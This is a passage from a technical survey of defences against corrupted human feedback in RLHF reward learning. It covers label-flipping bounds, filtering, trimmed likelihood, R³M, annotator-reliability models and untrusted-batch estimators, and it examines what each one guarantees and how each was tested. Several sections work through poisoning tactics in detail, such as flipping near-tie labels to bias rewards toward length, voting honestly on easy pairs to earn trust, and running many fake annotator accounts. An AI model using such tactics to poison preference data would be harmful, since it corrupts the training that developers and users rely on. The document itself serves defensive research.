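The vector o·x is the winner's feature scores minus the loser's. If A scores two points higher than B for accuracy and one point lower for brevity, x is (2, −1), so o·x is (2, −1) if A wins and (−2, 1) if B wins. The average of o·x over a dataset shows which features winners have more of than losers.

Logistic regression takes nothing else from the labels. The log of the Bradley–Terry probability equals

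log p = ½ θ · (o x) − log(2 cosh(θ · x / 2)),

and the second term is the same for both labels. Two datasets with the same feature differences and the same average of o·x therefore give the same fit, however different their individual labels are. Training usually starts near θ = 0, where every label has probability ½ and each comparison's gradient is −½ o·x. Later the gradient is −(1 − p) o·x, with the weight 1 − p from the discussion of Bradley–Terry above.

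Now let an attacker flip a set F of at most εn of the n labels. Each flip turns o·x into −o·x, so the average moves by 2/n times the sum of o·x over F. Take any direction v of length 1, and let σ² bound the average of (v · x)² in every direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift along v is at most

2 × √(|F|/n) × √((1/n) Σ (v · x)²) ≤ 2σ√ε,

where the sum runs over F. The limit is 0.2σ at ε = 1% and 0.4σ at ε = 4%, whatever the number of features. The gradient moves by at most half as much at any θ, because of the factor ½ in the formula for log p.

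This bound is for the plain average, with no robust method. It already has the order σ√ε, which no estimator can beat for general data with bounded covariance. The average doesn't need a filter to reach this order because the attacker can reverse a vector but can't lengthen it.

To cause the full shift, an adversary needs a fraction ε of the comparisons to have feature differences of size σ/√ε in one direction, which is 10σ at ε = 1%. If the feature differences are Gaussian, the most extreme 1% in any direction have an average size of only 2.9σ, and flipping all their labels moves the overall average by at most 0.058σ.

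A covariance filter can't improve on this at the start of fitting. Because o² = 1, the matrix (o x)(o x)ᵀ equals x xᵀ for either label, so flipping labels doesn't change the second moment in any direction. The variance is the second moment minus the squared mean, so it stays at or below σ² whichever labels are flipped. The filter's stopping threshold is 2.06σ² at ε = 1%, so it stops in the first round and removes nothing.

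A lower threshold wouldn't help much. If the honest mean along v is 0.3σ and flipped labels reduce it to 0.1σ, the variance rises from 0.91σ² to 0.99σ², and slightly more disagreement among honest annotators would have the same effect.

### Which flips become visible

Some flipped labels stand out when compared with a fitted model's predictions. In a large set of comparisons with a reward gap of 4, 98.2% of honest annotators choose the better response. If an attacker flips a random 5% of the labels, the share favoring the better response falls to 93.4%, and the fitted gap falls to 2.65.

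Even this distorted fit reveals the attack. Only 6.6% of the labels now favour the worse response, and about three-quarters of those are flips. The flips' share of the total squared length of the gradients rises from 5% at θ = 0 to 69% after fitting, because honest labels now have small weights and flipped ones have weights near 1.

Near-ties give no such signal. With a reward gap of 0.2, about 55% of honest annotators choose the better response. If the attacker again flips a random 5% of labels, nearly half of all labels favour the worse response. Only 6% of those are flips, so a rule that discarded them would mostly discard honest labels.

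Flipping near-ties can do harm because a pair can be tied in reward and still have a large feature difference. Suppose annotators don't care about length, so the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins half the time. An attacker who flips 5% of the labels in favour of the longer answer raises its share to 55%, and the model learns a reward gap of 0.20 in favour of length. Each flipped label then has a fitted probability of 55%, compared with 45% for an honest vote for the shorter answer, so a search for improbable labels would flag the honest votes first.

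### When the attacker also writes the responses

Filtering matters most when the attacker can alter or invent the prompts and responses, because he can then choose x as well as o. Suppose 1,000 honest comparisons all have a single feature difference of 1, and 731 annotators prefer the response with more of the feature. The fitted weight is 1, but adding one comparison in which o·x is −1,000,000 drops it to almost exactly zero. The factor 1 − p in the gradient never exceeds 1, but it multiplies x, which has no limit here.

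The same weakness has been a problem in linear regression for decades. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) cites older results showing that a single point with a corrupted input and output can have an unbounded effect on convex robust fits. Huber regression, for example, limits the influence of a large residual but not of a large input.

One remedy is to filter the inputs, ignoring the outputs, until their variance is close to 1 in every direction, and then run an ordinary robust regression on the remaining data. If the noise is independent of the inputs and has standard deviation σ, the corruption adds an error of order σε√log(1/ε) for Gaussian inputs with known covariance, and σ√ε when the covariance is unknown. Capping the length of each input would stop an attack that uses a single comparison with a huge input, but not a hiding attack that uses many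 fabricated comparisons at ordinary distances.

Another approach is to estimate the gradient robustly. At each training step, the developer computes the gradient for each comparison, uses a filter to estimate the mean gradient, and updates θ with that estimate. Labels and features influence training only through these gradients, so the same procedure handles corruption in both. Pensia and colleagues report that general methods of this type have suboptimal error rates for linear regression.

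The developer would also have to lower the threshold as the fit improves. In the example with a reward gap of 4, the mean squared length of the gradients, including those from flipped labels, falls from 4 at the start to about 1 after fitting, so a threshold suited to the first step would be far too high by the last.

### Trimmed maximum likelihood

A more direct way to use the fitted model is trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights θ and the share 1 − ε of the comparisons that together give the highest likelihood. Mandal and colleagues combine it with a filter on the feature differences:

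1. Split the comparisons at random into three equal parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate the second-moment matrix of the feature differences robustly.
3. Multiply the feature differences in the second part by the inverse square root of that matrix. This is called whitening, and it gives the honest ones about the same spread in every direction. Then filter them.
4. Starting from θ = 0, keep the share 1 − ε of the comparisons whose labels have the highest probability under the current θ.
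5. Refit θ to the kept comparisons by ordinary maximum likelihood and go back to step 4. Stop when the log-likelihood improves by less than ε².
6. Use the estimated rewards and the third part to train a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its outputs, with an existing corruption-robust method.

Steps 4 and 5 avoid a search through all subsets. They may not find the best solution, but the proof only requires a point from which no small move towards the true weights would help much. Steps 2 and 3 are needed because the alternation is reliable only if the feature differences are sound. The number of rounds is at most of order L/ε², where L bounds the length of an honest response's feature vector. With L = 1 and ε = 1%, this gives 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

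How much trimming helps depends on how one-sided the honest votes are. The table shows the exact trimmed fit for a single pair of responses, with 5% of the votes replaced and 5% trimmed.

| Honest share for A | Share after the attack | Honest reward gap | Ordinary fit after the attack | Trimmed fit after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 4.60 | 2.75 | 4.54 |
| 60% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
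| 50% | 55% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Trimming almost completely repairs the damage to a near-unanimous comparison. In the last two rows, the developer sees the same 55% and trims the same minority votes, which reduces the error in one case and increases it in the other. The data are identical in the two cases, so no method could do better in both.

Even when nobody has tampered with the votes, trimming 5% as a precaution somewhat exaggerates every majority. If 60% of honest annotators prefer A to B, the 5% of votes that fit the model worst are all for B. Removing them raises A's share to 63% and the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.54.

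The guarantee for θ requires uniform coverage: the honest feature differences must have a second moment of at least ξL in every direction. With failure probability δ, the error in θ is then at most a constant times

(ε/ξ) × exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))).

As ε shrinks, the bound falls almost in proportion to ε, a rate Mandal and colleagues write as ε^(1−o(1)). But the exponential factor is large for realistic values. It is about 102 for ε = 1%, δ = 5% and L = 1, so the bound is already around 1 before dividing by ξ.

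The largest possible ξ depends on the number of features, d. If each response's feature vector has length at most 1, a feature difference has length at most 2, and its second moments over d perpendicular directions add up to at most 4. So ξ can't exceed 4/d. The theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5ε, which limits ε to 0.8/d. With 100 features, the theorem doesn't cover even 1% corruption. With 80 features and exactly 1% corruption, its bound on the distance between the two weight vectors is at least 20 times an unspecified constant, but that distance can't exceed about 18 anyway. The method may work much better than this, but the theorem doesn't show that it does for a reward model with thousands of features.

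### From corrupted rewards to a cautious policy

Errors in θ are largest in directions where the data hardly vary. If the second moment of the feature differences along v is s², flipped labels can move the gradient by up to s√ε, while the curvature of the loss is at most s²/4. The fitted weight along v can therefore move by roughly 4√ε/s in the worst case. At ε = 1%, this is 0.4 for s = 1 and 4 for s = 0.1. For example, if all the responses are about the same length, a few flips can give length a large weight. A policy trained on that reward may then produce answers much longer than any that annotators saw.

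Mandal and colleagues learn a pessimistic policy. Their algorithm collects all reward weights that explain the labels nearly as well as the fitted ones, with an allowance for corruption. It then looks among these for the weights under which the best policy has the smallest advantage over a reference policy, and returns the best policy for those weights. It uses a reference policy because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

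They prove three results for tasks of H steps in which the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states are linear in d known features. The suboptimality gap is the expected total reward of a target policy minus that of the learned policy. In the table, κ grows as honest preferences become more one-sided. It is 4 when comparisons are evenly split and about 100 when some are split 99 to 1.

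| Coverage assumption | What the honest data must cover | Order of the suboptimality gap | Runs of the robust policy-learning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage, ξ | Every feature direction | ε^(1−o(1)) (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ | 1 |
| Relative condition number, R | Directions in which the target policy's features vary | κH²d√(Rε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(Rε)^(1/4) | H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ |
| Generalized coverage ratio, ν | The target policy's average features | νκH²d^(3/2)√ε | About 1/ε |

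R is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the second moment under the target policy to the second moment in the data. ν measures how strongly the data must be reweighted to match the target's average features. The formal statement of the third result also assumes that R is finite, so the third result doesn't simply replace the second. The first row omits the factor exp(2L), where L can be as large as √H.

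The second result has the slowest rate because of how the algorithm finds the pessimistic weights. It needs the slope of the best policy's value with respect to θ, but the existing robust method returns only the value, with an error of order √ε. The algorithm therefore estimates the slope by changing θ slightly at random and comparing the values. Changes that are too small produce differences smaller than the errors in the values, while changes that are too large make the slope inaccurate. The best compromise leaves an error of order ε^(1/4).

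For the third result, Mandal and colleagues build a new method that also returns the average features of its policy, which are the slope. The method computes the gradient at each step with a robust mean whose error is of order √ε times the spread. This change improves the rate to √ε.

The results under the two weaker assumptions require a lot of computation or data. With H = 1, d = 10 and ε = 1%, the second result needs on the order of 10¹¹ runs of the policy-learning method, and the third needs about 10⁸ comparisons if ν = 1. Total rewards lie between −H√d and H√d, so no gap can exceed 2H√d. With H = ν = 1 and κ = 4, the third bound exceeds this limit at 1% corruption with more than five features. With 1,000 features, it is informative only if the attacker controls fewer than about one comparison in four million. These figures ignore further constants.

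The only test was a preliminary simulation in a large grid world with linear features. Mandal and colleagues call an experiment on fine-tuning language models interesting but challenging and leave it to future work.

### One correction for each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose R³M, a method that developers can add to an ordinary neural reward model. It adds a correction c to the reward gap of each comparison, so that the recorded label has probability

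1/(1 + exp(−(reward of winner − reward of loser + c))).

A large positive c explains away a label that the rewards contradict. The fit minimizes −log p plus a penalty of λ|c| for each comparison. This ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the correction, makes most corrections exactly zero. For given rewards, the best correction is

c = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (reward of winner − reward of loser), 0),

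so training alternates between this formula and a normal gradient step, at almost no extra cost.

If the model gives a label a probability p below 1 − λ, the correction raises that probability to exactly 1 − λ. The label's weight in the gradient is then λ instead of 1 − p. R³M therefore caps each label's weight at λ, whereas trimming removes some labels. With λ = 0.9, the cap affects only labels the model gives less than a 10% chance. With λ = 0.5, it affects every label the model rates less likely than not.

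A low cap exaggerates majorities, just as trimming does. If 60% of honest annotators prefer A and λ is 0.5, the cap reduces the influence of the 40% who prefer B, and the fitted probability for A rises to 67%.

The theorem for R³M covers single-step tasks with a finite number of prompts and responses. It assumes that s of the n comparisons have a nonzero true correction and that both rewards and corrections are bounded. It then bounds the average squared error in the reward gaps by a quantity of order s/n + d/n, where d is the number of prompt–response pairs. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the method recovers the true reward as n grows, provided that s grows more slowly than n. If a constant 1% of labels are corrupted, s/n stays at 1% and the bound does not shrink to zero.

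However, the theorem sets the penalty at a level equivalent to λ = 1 for each comparison. At that level, a correction always increases the penalty by more than it reduces the loss, because the loss falls by only 1 − p per unit of correction. Every fitted correction is therefore zero, and the theorem in effect describes ordinary maximum likelihood without R³M. This agrees with the bound on flips above, since a gradient error of order √ε gives a squared error of order ε, or s/n. The theorem shows that a few outliers do limited damage to the ordinary fit, but it gives no reason to prefer the corrected fit.

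The constants are also large. If the bounds on the squared rewards and on the corrections are both 1, the guaranteed error is below the largest possible error only if fewer than about 0.3% of comparisons are outliers.

The case for R³M therefore depends on the experiments. Bukharin and colleagues first trained three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. They generated labels from the true reward and corrupted them in three ways. The first made choices more random when the rewards were close. The second gave too much weight to the end of each clip, and the third flipped the labels on the pairs with the largest reward differences. They tested each type of corruption at three strengths, with ten runs per setting.

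R³M's average score was higher than the ordinary loss's in all but one of the 27 settings. The exception was HalfCheetah with 6.25% of the clearest pairs flipped, where it scored 0.90 against 0.94, with 1 being the score of a robot trained on the true reward. When the team flipped 25% of the pairs in this way, R³M scored 0.21 against 0.09 on HalfCheetah, 0.26 against 0.21 on Ant and 0.16 against 0.08 on Hopper, but neither method had learned much. The gains were more useful when the labels were very random. At the highest noise level on HalfCheetah, for example, R³M scored 0.89 against 0.79. The team chose the training settings by the robots' true performance, and a developer who needs human feedback couldn't tune λ that way.

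For language models, they added the corrections to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained Llama-2 7B on existing human preferences about summaries and dialogue, without adding any corruption. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared its answers to 800 prompts per task with those of the model before preference training:

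| Method | Dialogue win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO with R³M | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| DPO after filtering out doubtful pairs | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| SLiC-HF, another training loss | 62.3% | 58.4% |

With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. R³M's gains of more than four points over DPO are therefore suggestive, but its lead over SLiC-HF in dialogue could easily be chance. R³M also stayed ahead of DPO at every tested level of added random label flipping.

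R³M gave nonzero corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that both datasets contain noisy preferences, and Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that received corrections. But the percentages depend on λ, and an honest minority vote on a lopsided comparison gets a correction just as a flipped label does, so they aren't estimates of the corruption rate.

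### Several agents with different preferences

Trimmed maximum likelihood also works when several agents act together, such as vehicles sharing a road, and each has its own reward. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), each comparison has one label per agent. An attacker who has seen the whole dataset may alter the labels and the recorded behaviour in any share of comparisons below one half. The rewards and transitions must again be linear.

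The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The error is the sum of what each agent could still gain by doing so. For n agents, the error is at most of order nε^(1−o(1)) if the data cover every feature direction, and at most of order n√ε if they cover only an equilibrium and deviations from it by a single agent. The second bound also grows with H^(5/2) and d^(3/4), and both bounds have an additional term for sampling error.

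Neither algorithm is practical, because computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. Nika and colleagues therefore also consider coarse correlated equilibria, in which agents may follow a shared random plan and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. This keeps the √ε rate and reduces the running time to quasi-polynomial, slightly worse than polynomial. They couldn't use the primal–dual method that gave the √ε rate for a single agent, because no such theory exists for these games. Instead of the slope, they use average feature differences from the data, which are biased but close enough for the proof.

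### Learning while the feedback arrives

The methods so far work on a fixed dataset. In online learning, the system uses earlier labels to choose what to do next, so a flipped label can also change which data it collects later.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that gets one comparison per episode, always against the same reference behaviour. The attacker sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and may flip at most C labels in K episodes. The learner is given C. Its objective is the average outcome in the worst share q of cases, for example the worst 20%. This objective is sensitive to corruption because an error that affects only those cases counts up to 1/q times as much as in an ordinary average.

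The defence limits each label's influence before the label arrives. If a comparison's feature difference points in a direction that earlier data barely cover, the algorithm gives the comparison less weight so that a flipped label can't move the estimate far. The weight depends only on the features, so unlike trimming, this method doesn't penalize a label for disagreeing with the majority.

Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over all episodes. Leaving out logarithms and a constant for the preference model, it is of order

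d√(K/q) + dC/q

when the learner knows how its actions affect the environment. If the number of flips stays fixed, the average regret per episode goes to zero. If a constant share ε of labels is flipped, it settles at order dε/q instead. When the learner also has to learn how the environment responds, its observations of the environment must be clean, and the regret has a further term.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a two-step synthetic task with two reward features. With 20 flips in 6,000 episodes and q = 20%, its regret was 2,603 to 2,700 across four types of attack, about half the 5,367 to 5,505 of the same method without the weights. A version that ignored corruption sometimes had even lower regret, so the robust version may not be the best choice for a developer who only cares about performance on a task like this one. But the confidence sets of the version that ignored corruption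 became unreliable, and with 80 flips they failed to contain the true reward in every trial.

Repeated judgements allow another defence. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, the learner compares each new behaviour with a reference m times, and the attacker may flip at most C of those m labels. The learner, which again knows C, raises the observed vote share by a fraction C/(C + m) of its distance from 1. With 100 votes and C = 5, a share of 50% becomes 52.4%. If the attacker flipped five votes against a behaviour whose true share was 55%, this recovers about half of the lost share. If the attacker flipped votes in favour of a bad behaviour, the correction slightly increases the error.

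The guarantee covers both cases because it requires so many votes that neither the flips nor the correction matters much. For the experimental 11-by-11 grid world, the theorem requires the flipped share C/m to be below about 0.6 in a million. Yang and colleagues' settings imply about eight trillion simulated votes for each behaviour, of which the attacker flips 1.4 million. Under this attack, the defended learner chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as the undefended learner without an attack. But changing the vote share by 0.00002 percentage points would hardly have harmed the undefended learner either, so the experiment provides little evidence that the defence works.

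### Choosing between the methods

The right method depends mainly on what the attacker can change. An annotator who only chooses between two given responses can flip labels but can't change x. A user who writes the prompts, or an insider who edits the file, can do both, and only the first two methods below cover that case.

| Method | What the attacker may corrupt | If a constant share ε is corrupted | What was tested |
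|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels, responses or both | Gap of order ε^(1−o(1)), √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on coverage | A preliminary grid-world simulation |
| Nika and colleagues | Labels, behaviour or both | Gap of order ε^(1−o(1)) or √ε | Contributions are theoretical |
| R³M | Labels | No consistency; reward error of order √ε | Three simulated robots and Llama-2 7B |
| Ni and Lai | At most C labels in total | Regret per episode of order ε | A two-step synthetic task |
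| Yang and colleagues | At most C of m votes per behaviour | Allowed only if ε is tiny | An 11-by-11 grid world |

R³M can be added to language model training with a few lines of code, but its theorem doesn't explain why it should work. The methods with stronger proofs rely on linear rewards and known features. A reasonable compromise might be to filter the last-layer feature differences when outsiders can supply text, then cap or trim improbable labels and check how many honest minority votes this removes. Nobody has proved a guarantee for that combination in a neural reward model.

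All five methods also ignore which annotator gave each label.

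## When whole annotators are corrupted

A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can average each person's labels, then look for unusual people instead of unusual labels. If an honest annotator gives n independent labels with variance at most σ² in every direction, their average has variance at most σ²/n. A filter run on these averages has an error of order σ√(ε/n), where ε is now the corrupted share of annotators.

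With ε = 5% and n = 100, this is 0.022σ, compared with 0.22σ if the developer pools the labels and ignores who gave them. The filter's proven bound also falls by a factor of ten, from 0.59σ to 0.059σ. Achieving this accuracy takes on the order of d/ε annotators, which is 2,000 people and 200,000 labels for vectors of 100 numbers.

Grouping labels by annotator also exposes some attacks that a filter on single labels misses. Flipping labels leaves the second moment unchanged but changes the annotator's average. Suppose differences in length between two responses are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the responses that honest annotators prefer are 0.3σ longer on average. A hostile 5% of annotators always pick the shorter response, so their individual averages are near −0.8σ, and they lower the overall average by 0.055σ. If each annotator gives 100 labels, the hostile annotators also raise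 the variance of the individual averages from 0.009σ² to 0.066σ², nearly three times the filter's threshold of 0.023σ². The filter removes most of their weight in the first round.

### The untrusted-batch model

Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant introduced the untrusted-batch model in 2018. A batch is all the labels from one annotator, and an adversary fully controls a share ε of the batches. They studied data with a limited set of values, such as votes, and measured error by total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no vote is the error in the vote share.

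Suppose each annotator compares models A and B on 100 random prompts, and honest annotators prefer A 60% of the time on average. The share of votes for A varies across honest annotators with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If 5% of annotators always vote for B, they lower A's overall share by 3 points, but their individual shares are 12 standard deviations from the honest mean. If they stay within two standard deviations to avoid detection, they lower it by only half a point. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) gives a target error of order ε√(log(1/ε)/n) for this problem, which is about 0.9 points for ε = 0.05 and n = 100. If the votes are instead pooled without annotator labels, an adversary who controls 5% of them can move the share by 5 points.

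Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches*, extend the model to long vectors and to honest annotators who are not all alike. They measure heterogeneity by a number α, and analyse two versions. With σ set to 1, these are:

| | Shifted means | Corrupted labels in honest batches |
|---|---|---|
| What honest annotators may do | Each has their own mean, within √α of the target | All have the target mean, but the adversary replaces a share α of each person's labels |
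| Order of the error | √(ε/n) + √α | √α |
| Limits | ε and α each below 10% | ε + 5α below 1/18 |

Sampling adds an error of order √(d/(nN)) for N annotators. Both versions assume strong contamination, and the corrupted annotators can coordinate.

The error bounds can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The proof for the √(ε/n) term reuses the constant and spiked distributions behind the √ε floor, but puts the spike at √(n/ε) with probability ε/n. With ε = 5% and n = 100, the spike is at 44.7 and occurs once in 2,000 labels, so about 4.9% of annotators record it at least once. An adversary who takes over those annotators and sets their labels to 0 makes the two distributions look identical, although their means differ by 0.022. The proof for the √α term in the shifted-means version is simpler. If every honest annotator is shifted by √α in the same direction, the shift can't be detected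 from the data.

When honest batches contain corrupted labels, the √α term dominates the √(ε/n) term. An adversary who corrupts a batch of n labels must replace at least one of them, so α is at least 1/n, which is larger than ε/n.

### When more labels per person stop helping

If ε = 5% and α = 1% in the shifted-means version, the two error terms are equal at n = ε/α = 5 labels per person. Each term is then 0.1, so collecting more labels per person can at most halve the total error.

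But the √α term depends on what the developer wants to estimate. It is there because all honest annotators might differ from the target in the same way, as paid annotators might differ from the public. If the target is the average of the honest annotators, their differences cancel out. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show, as a step towards their main result, that the estimate is within order √(ε(1/n + α)) of that average.

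| Labels per person | Fixed outside target | Average of these honest annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.032 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.022 |

These figures leave out constants and sampling error. In the last column, extra labels keep helping until n is about 1/α, or 100. A developer who trusts how the annotators were recruited therefore has good reason to collect far more than five labels from each. If the developer doubts the recruitment, fixing it would help more than collecting extra labels.

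The example doesn't meet the condition for the version that allows corrupted labels in honest batches, because ε + 5α would be 10%, almost twice the limit. At ε = 5%, α must be below 0.11%, and since α is at least 1/n, every annotator would have to give more than 900 labels. Even with almost no hostile annotators, the theorem requires more than 90 labels per annotator.

### The sum-of-squares method

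For shifted means, the algorithm looks for a large group of annotators whose averages vary little. Its unknowns are a 1 (keep) or 0 (drop) for each annotator and an estimate of each annotator's clean average. Polynomial constraints on these unknowns require that the group include nearly everyone, that the estimated clean average of each annotator in the group equal the observed one, and that the variance of the estimated clean averages be at most 2(1/n + α) in every direction. Any solution has an accurate mean, for the same reason that any large subset with small covariance does.

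The sum-of-squares relaxation avoids a search through every subset by looking for averages over a random mix of solutions instead of a single solution. The algorithm chooses a number for the average of each unknown and of each product of a few unknowns. It enforces only some of the rules that real averages obey, mainly that the average of a square is never negative. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The resulting numbers may not come from any real mix of solutions, but the proof that solutions have accurate means still applies to them because it uses only the rules that the algorithm enforces.

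When honest annotators' batches contain corrupted labels, a single huge label can shift an honest annotator's average by any amount, so the raw averages are unreliable. The program therefore has a second set of variables that keep or drop individual labels, and it must keep at least a fraction 1 − α of the labels from each annotator it selects. The kept labels, pooled across annotators, must have variance at most 2, which removes gross outliers. The averages of each annotator's kept labels must have variance at most 1/n + α/ε, a bound that uses the fact that averaging reduces noise.

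The paper has no experiments, and semidefinite programs of this kind are slow. For shifted means, a developer could instead run the ordinary filter on the personal averages with a variance bound of 1/n + α. The filter's proof covers this case if the honest averages in the sample meet the bound. If ε and α are unknown, Aliakbarpour and colleagues suggest starting with large guesses, halving them repeatedly, and checking each estimate against a small set of clean data.

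### Different prompts, short batches and extra accounts

The theorems assume that an honest annotator's labels are independent draws from one distribution. This is reasonable if the developer assigns prompts at random, but many projects send prompts to specialists. In NVIDIA's dataset, for instance, one vendor's annotators judged the multilingual prompts. Suppose programmers mostly judge coding answers, and the better coding answers are 0.3σ longer than the better answers to other prompts. The programmers' averages then differ from other annotators' by 0.3σ, even if they all have the same taste. That difference alone raises α to 0.09, just under the limit of 0.1.

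Many annotators also give few labels. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) notes that sources with large batches are often hard to find. Most users who rate films, for example, rate only a few. NVIDIA's annotators gave about 19 labels each. With ε = 5%, n = 19 still gives a useful reduction in the corruption term, from 0.22σ to 0.051σ. But 19 is an average, and the theorems assume batches of equal size. An account that gives only one label is as hard to check as an anonymous label.

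A more serious problem is that ε is a share of accounts, and one person may have several. Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators are hostile, and each opens ten accounts while everyone else has one. The hostile share rises from 1% to 9.2%, and the √(ε/n) term triples. With twelve accounts each, they exceed the theorem's 10% limit. Weighting accounts by the number of labels they give would stop an attacker gaining influence by splitting the same work between accounts, but he could still gain influence by giving more labels. Ten accounts run by one careful person can look just like ten people who agree, so statistics can't fix this, and the developer needs identity checks or payment records.

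### Estimating how reliable each person is

Filtering lowers the weight of people who are far from the average. Another approach estimates how reliable each person is and weights their votes accordingly. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979. In its simplest form for yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
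2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy q from how often they agree with the current answers.
3. Recompute the answers, giving each vote a weight of log(q/(1 − q)), and go back to step 2 until the answers settle.

An annotator with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2 and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.4, so one annotator at 90% outvotes five at 60%. An annotator at 50% gets no weight. One at 10% gets −2.2, so their vote counts as a vote for the opposite answer.

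There are two common ways to add reliability to Bradley–Terry. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, assumes that an annotator reports the preference the model predicts with probability q and reverses it otherwise. The alternative multiplies the reward gap by a reliability β between −1 and 1:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

The parameters q and β describe different kinds of carelessness. With a gap of 4, an annotator with q = 0.9 and one with β = 0.5 both choose the better response about 88% of the time. With a gap of 8, the first rises only to 90%, while the second reaches 98%. So q suits someone who sometimes clicks without reading, and β suits someone who reads but misses fine distinctions.

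Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit β and the rewards together, without using questions with known answers. Their algorithm alternates between updating every worker's β with the rewards fixed and updating the rewards with every β fixed. They tested it on 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older. On the original data, from which the publishers had already removed poor workers, it ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, only slightly more than the 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. The team then added artificial spammers who answered at random, always chose one side of the screen, or gave reversed answers. As the spammers' share rose to 44.4%, the methods that estimate reliability stayed much more accurate than plain Bradley–Terry.

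The convergence theorem doesn't cover this experiment. It requires the number of comparisons to be at least a constant multiple of the number of workers times the number of items. For the faces, that product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of comparisons available. The theorem also assumes that workers and items are paired at random, and it limits rewards to between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a perfect annotator would choose the better item at most 55% of the time. In the team's synthetic tests, all methods got worse as the number of comparisons per worker fell, because each new worker adds another β to estimate.

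### Trust, ignore or invert

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to train simulated robots while the feedback arrives. Each expert has a trust value, which plays the role of β, and a neural network learns the reward. An expert's trust rises when their labels agree with the current reward and falls when they don't. It should settle near zero for someone who answers at random and below zero for someone who consistently reverses the right answer. The model inverts labels from experts with negative trust, so those labels still help.

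Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone can't distinguish three honest experts and one liar from three liars and one honest expert. The method resolves this by starting with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every annotator. The first step is then an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, in which the larger group of annotators determines the sign of the rewards.

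In 200 simulated runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, this start found the right direction every time, while a large random start found it in only 36% of runs. With one reliable expert and three adversaries, this start never found it. With ten experts in every possible mixture, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. An attacker with enough accounts could therefore not only outvote the honest annotators but also make the system count their votes in his favour.

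With an honest majority, inversion worked well. In one robot task with three reliable experts and one adversary, the method succeeded about 85% of the time, while a standard method that gives everyone equal trust stayed near zero. In another task with only 500 comparisons, a consistent adversary was more useful than a random voter: the group scored 533 with the adversary and 263 with the random voter instead. But an attacker has no reason to be consistent. When the simulated adversary reversed only 25% or 50% of his labels, his trust ended near zero or slightly positive, so the model could no longer use his false labels.

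### Honest on easy pairs

A smarter attacker would choose which labels to corrupt. All these methods give each person a single reliability, so he can earn a high one by voting honestly on easy pairs, then lie on the pairs he cares about. Suppose he judges 80 pairs with a reward gap of 4 and 20 near-ties with a gap of 0.2. He votes like an honest annotator on the easy pairs but picks the worse response in every near-tie. If the rewards are known, the β that best fits his votes is 0.92, compared with 1 for an honest annotator. The difference is small because the fit weights each vote by the reward gap. Counting agreement instead would lower his score more, to 79% compared with 90% for an honest annotator, but he would still have more than half of an honest annotator's weight.

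Test questions don't stop this annotator either. Workers on the face dataset had to pass a test that used pairs with a large age difference, since test questions need a clear right answer, and he would answer those pairs correctly.

If 5% of annotators use this tactic to favour the longer of two equally good answers, the model learns a reward gap of 0.10 in favour of length. Filtering annotators by their personal averages would also miss them. If the answers in each near-tie differ in length by σ, each attacker's average over 100 labels is only 0.2σ too high, or two standard deviations. The filter's guarantee still holds because the attackers move the overall average by only 0.01σ, but they move the average over near-ties, which they were targeting, by 0.05σ.

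One option is to filter the near-ties separately. In this example, that would catch the attackers once each annotator had judged about 30 near-ties, which is more labels than NVIDIA's annotators gave in total. Another option is to let each annotator's reliability vary with difficulty, which Hosseini and colleagues leave for future work. This would also need more labels per person, since it means estimating several reliabilities for each annotator.

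### Does filtering delete honest minorities?

Some annotators who differ from the majority are honest. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. A model trained on the average learns to answer directly, which serves the 40% poorly. She argues that averaging treats real disagreement as noise, and that the annotators behind current datasets are mainly English-speaking, Western and educated.

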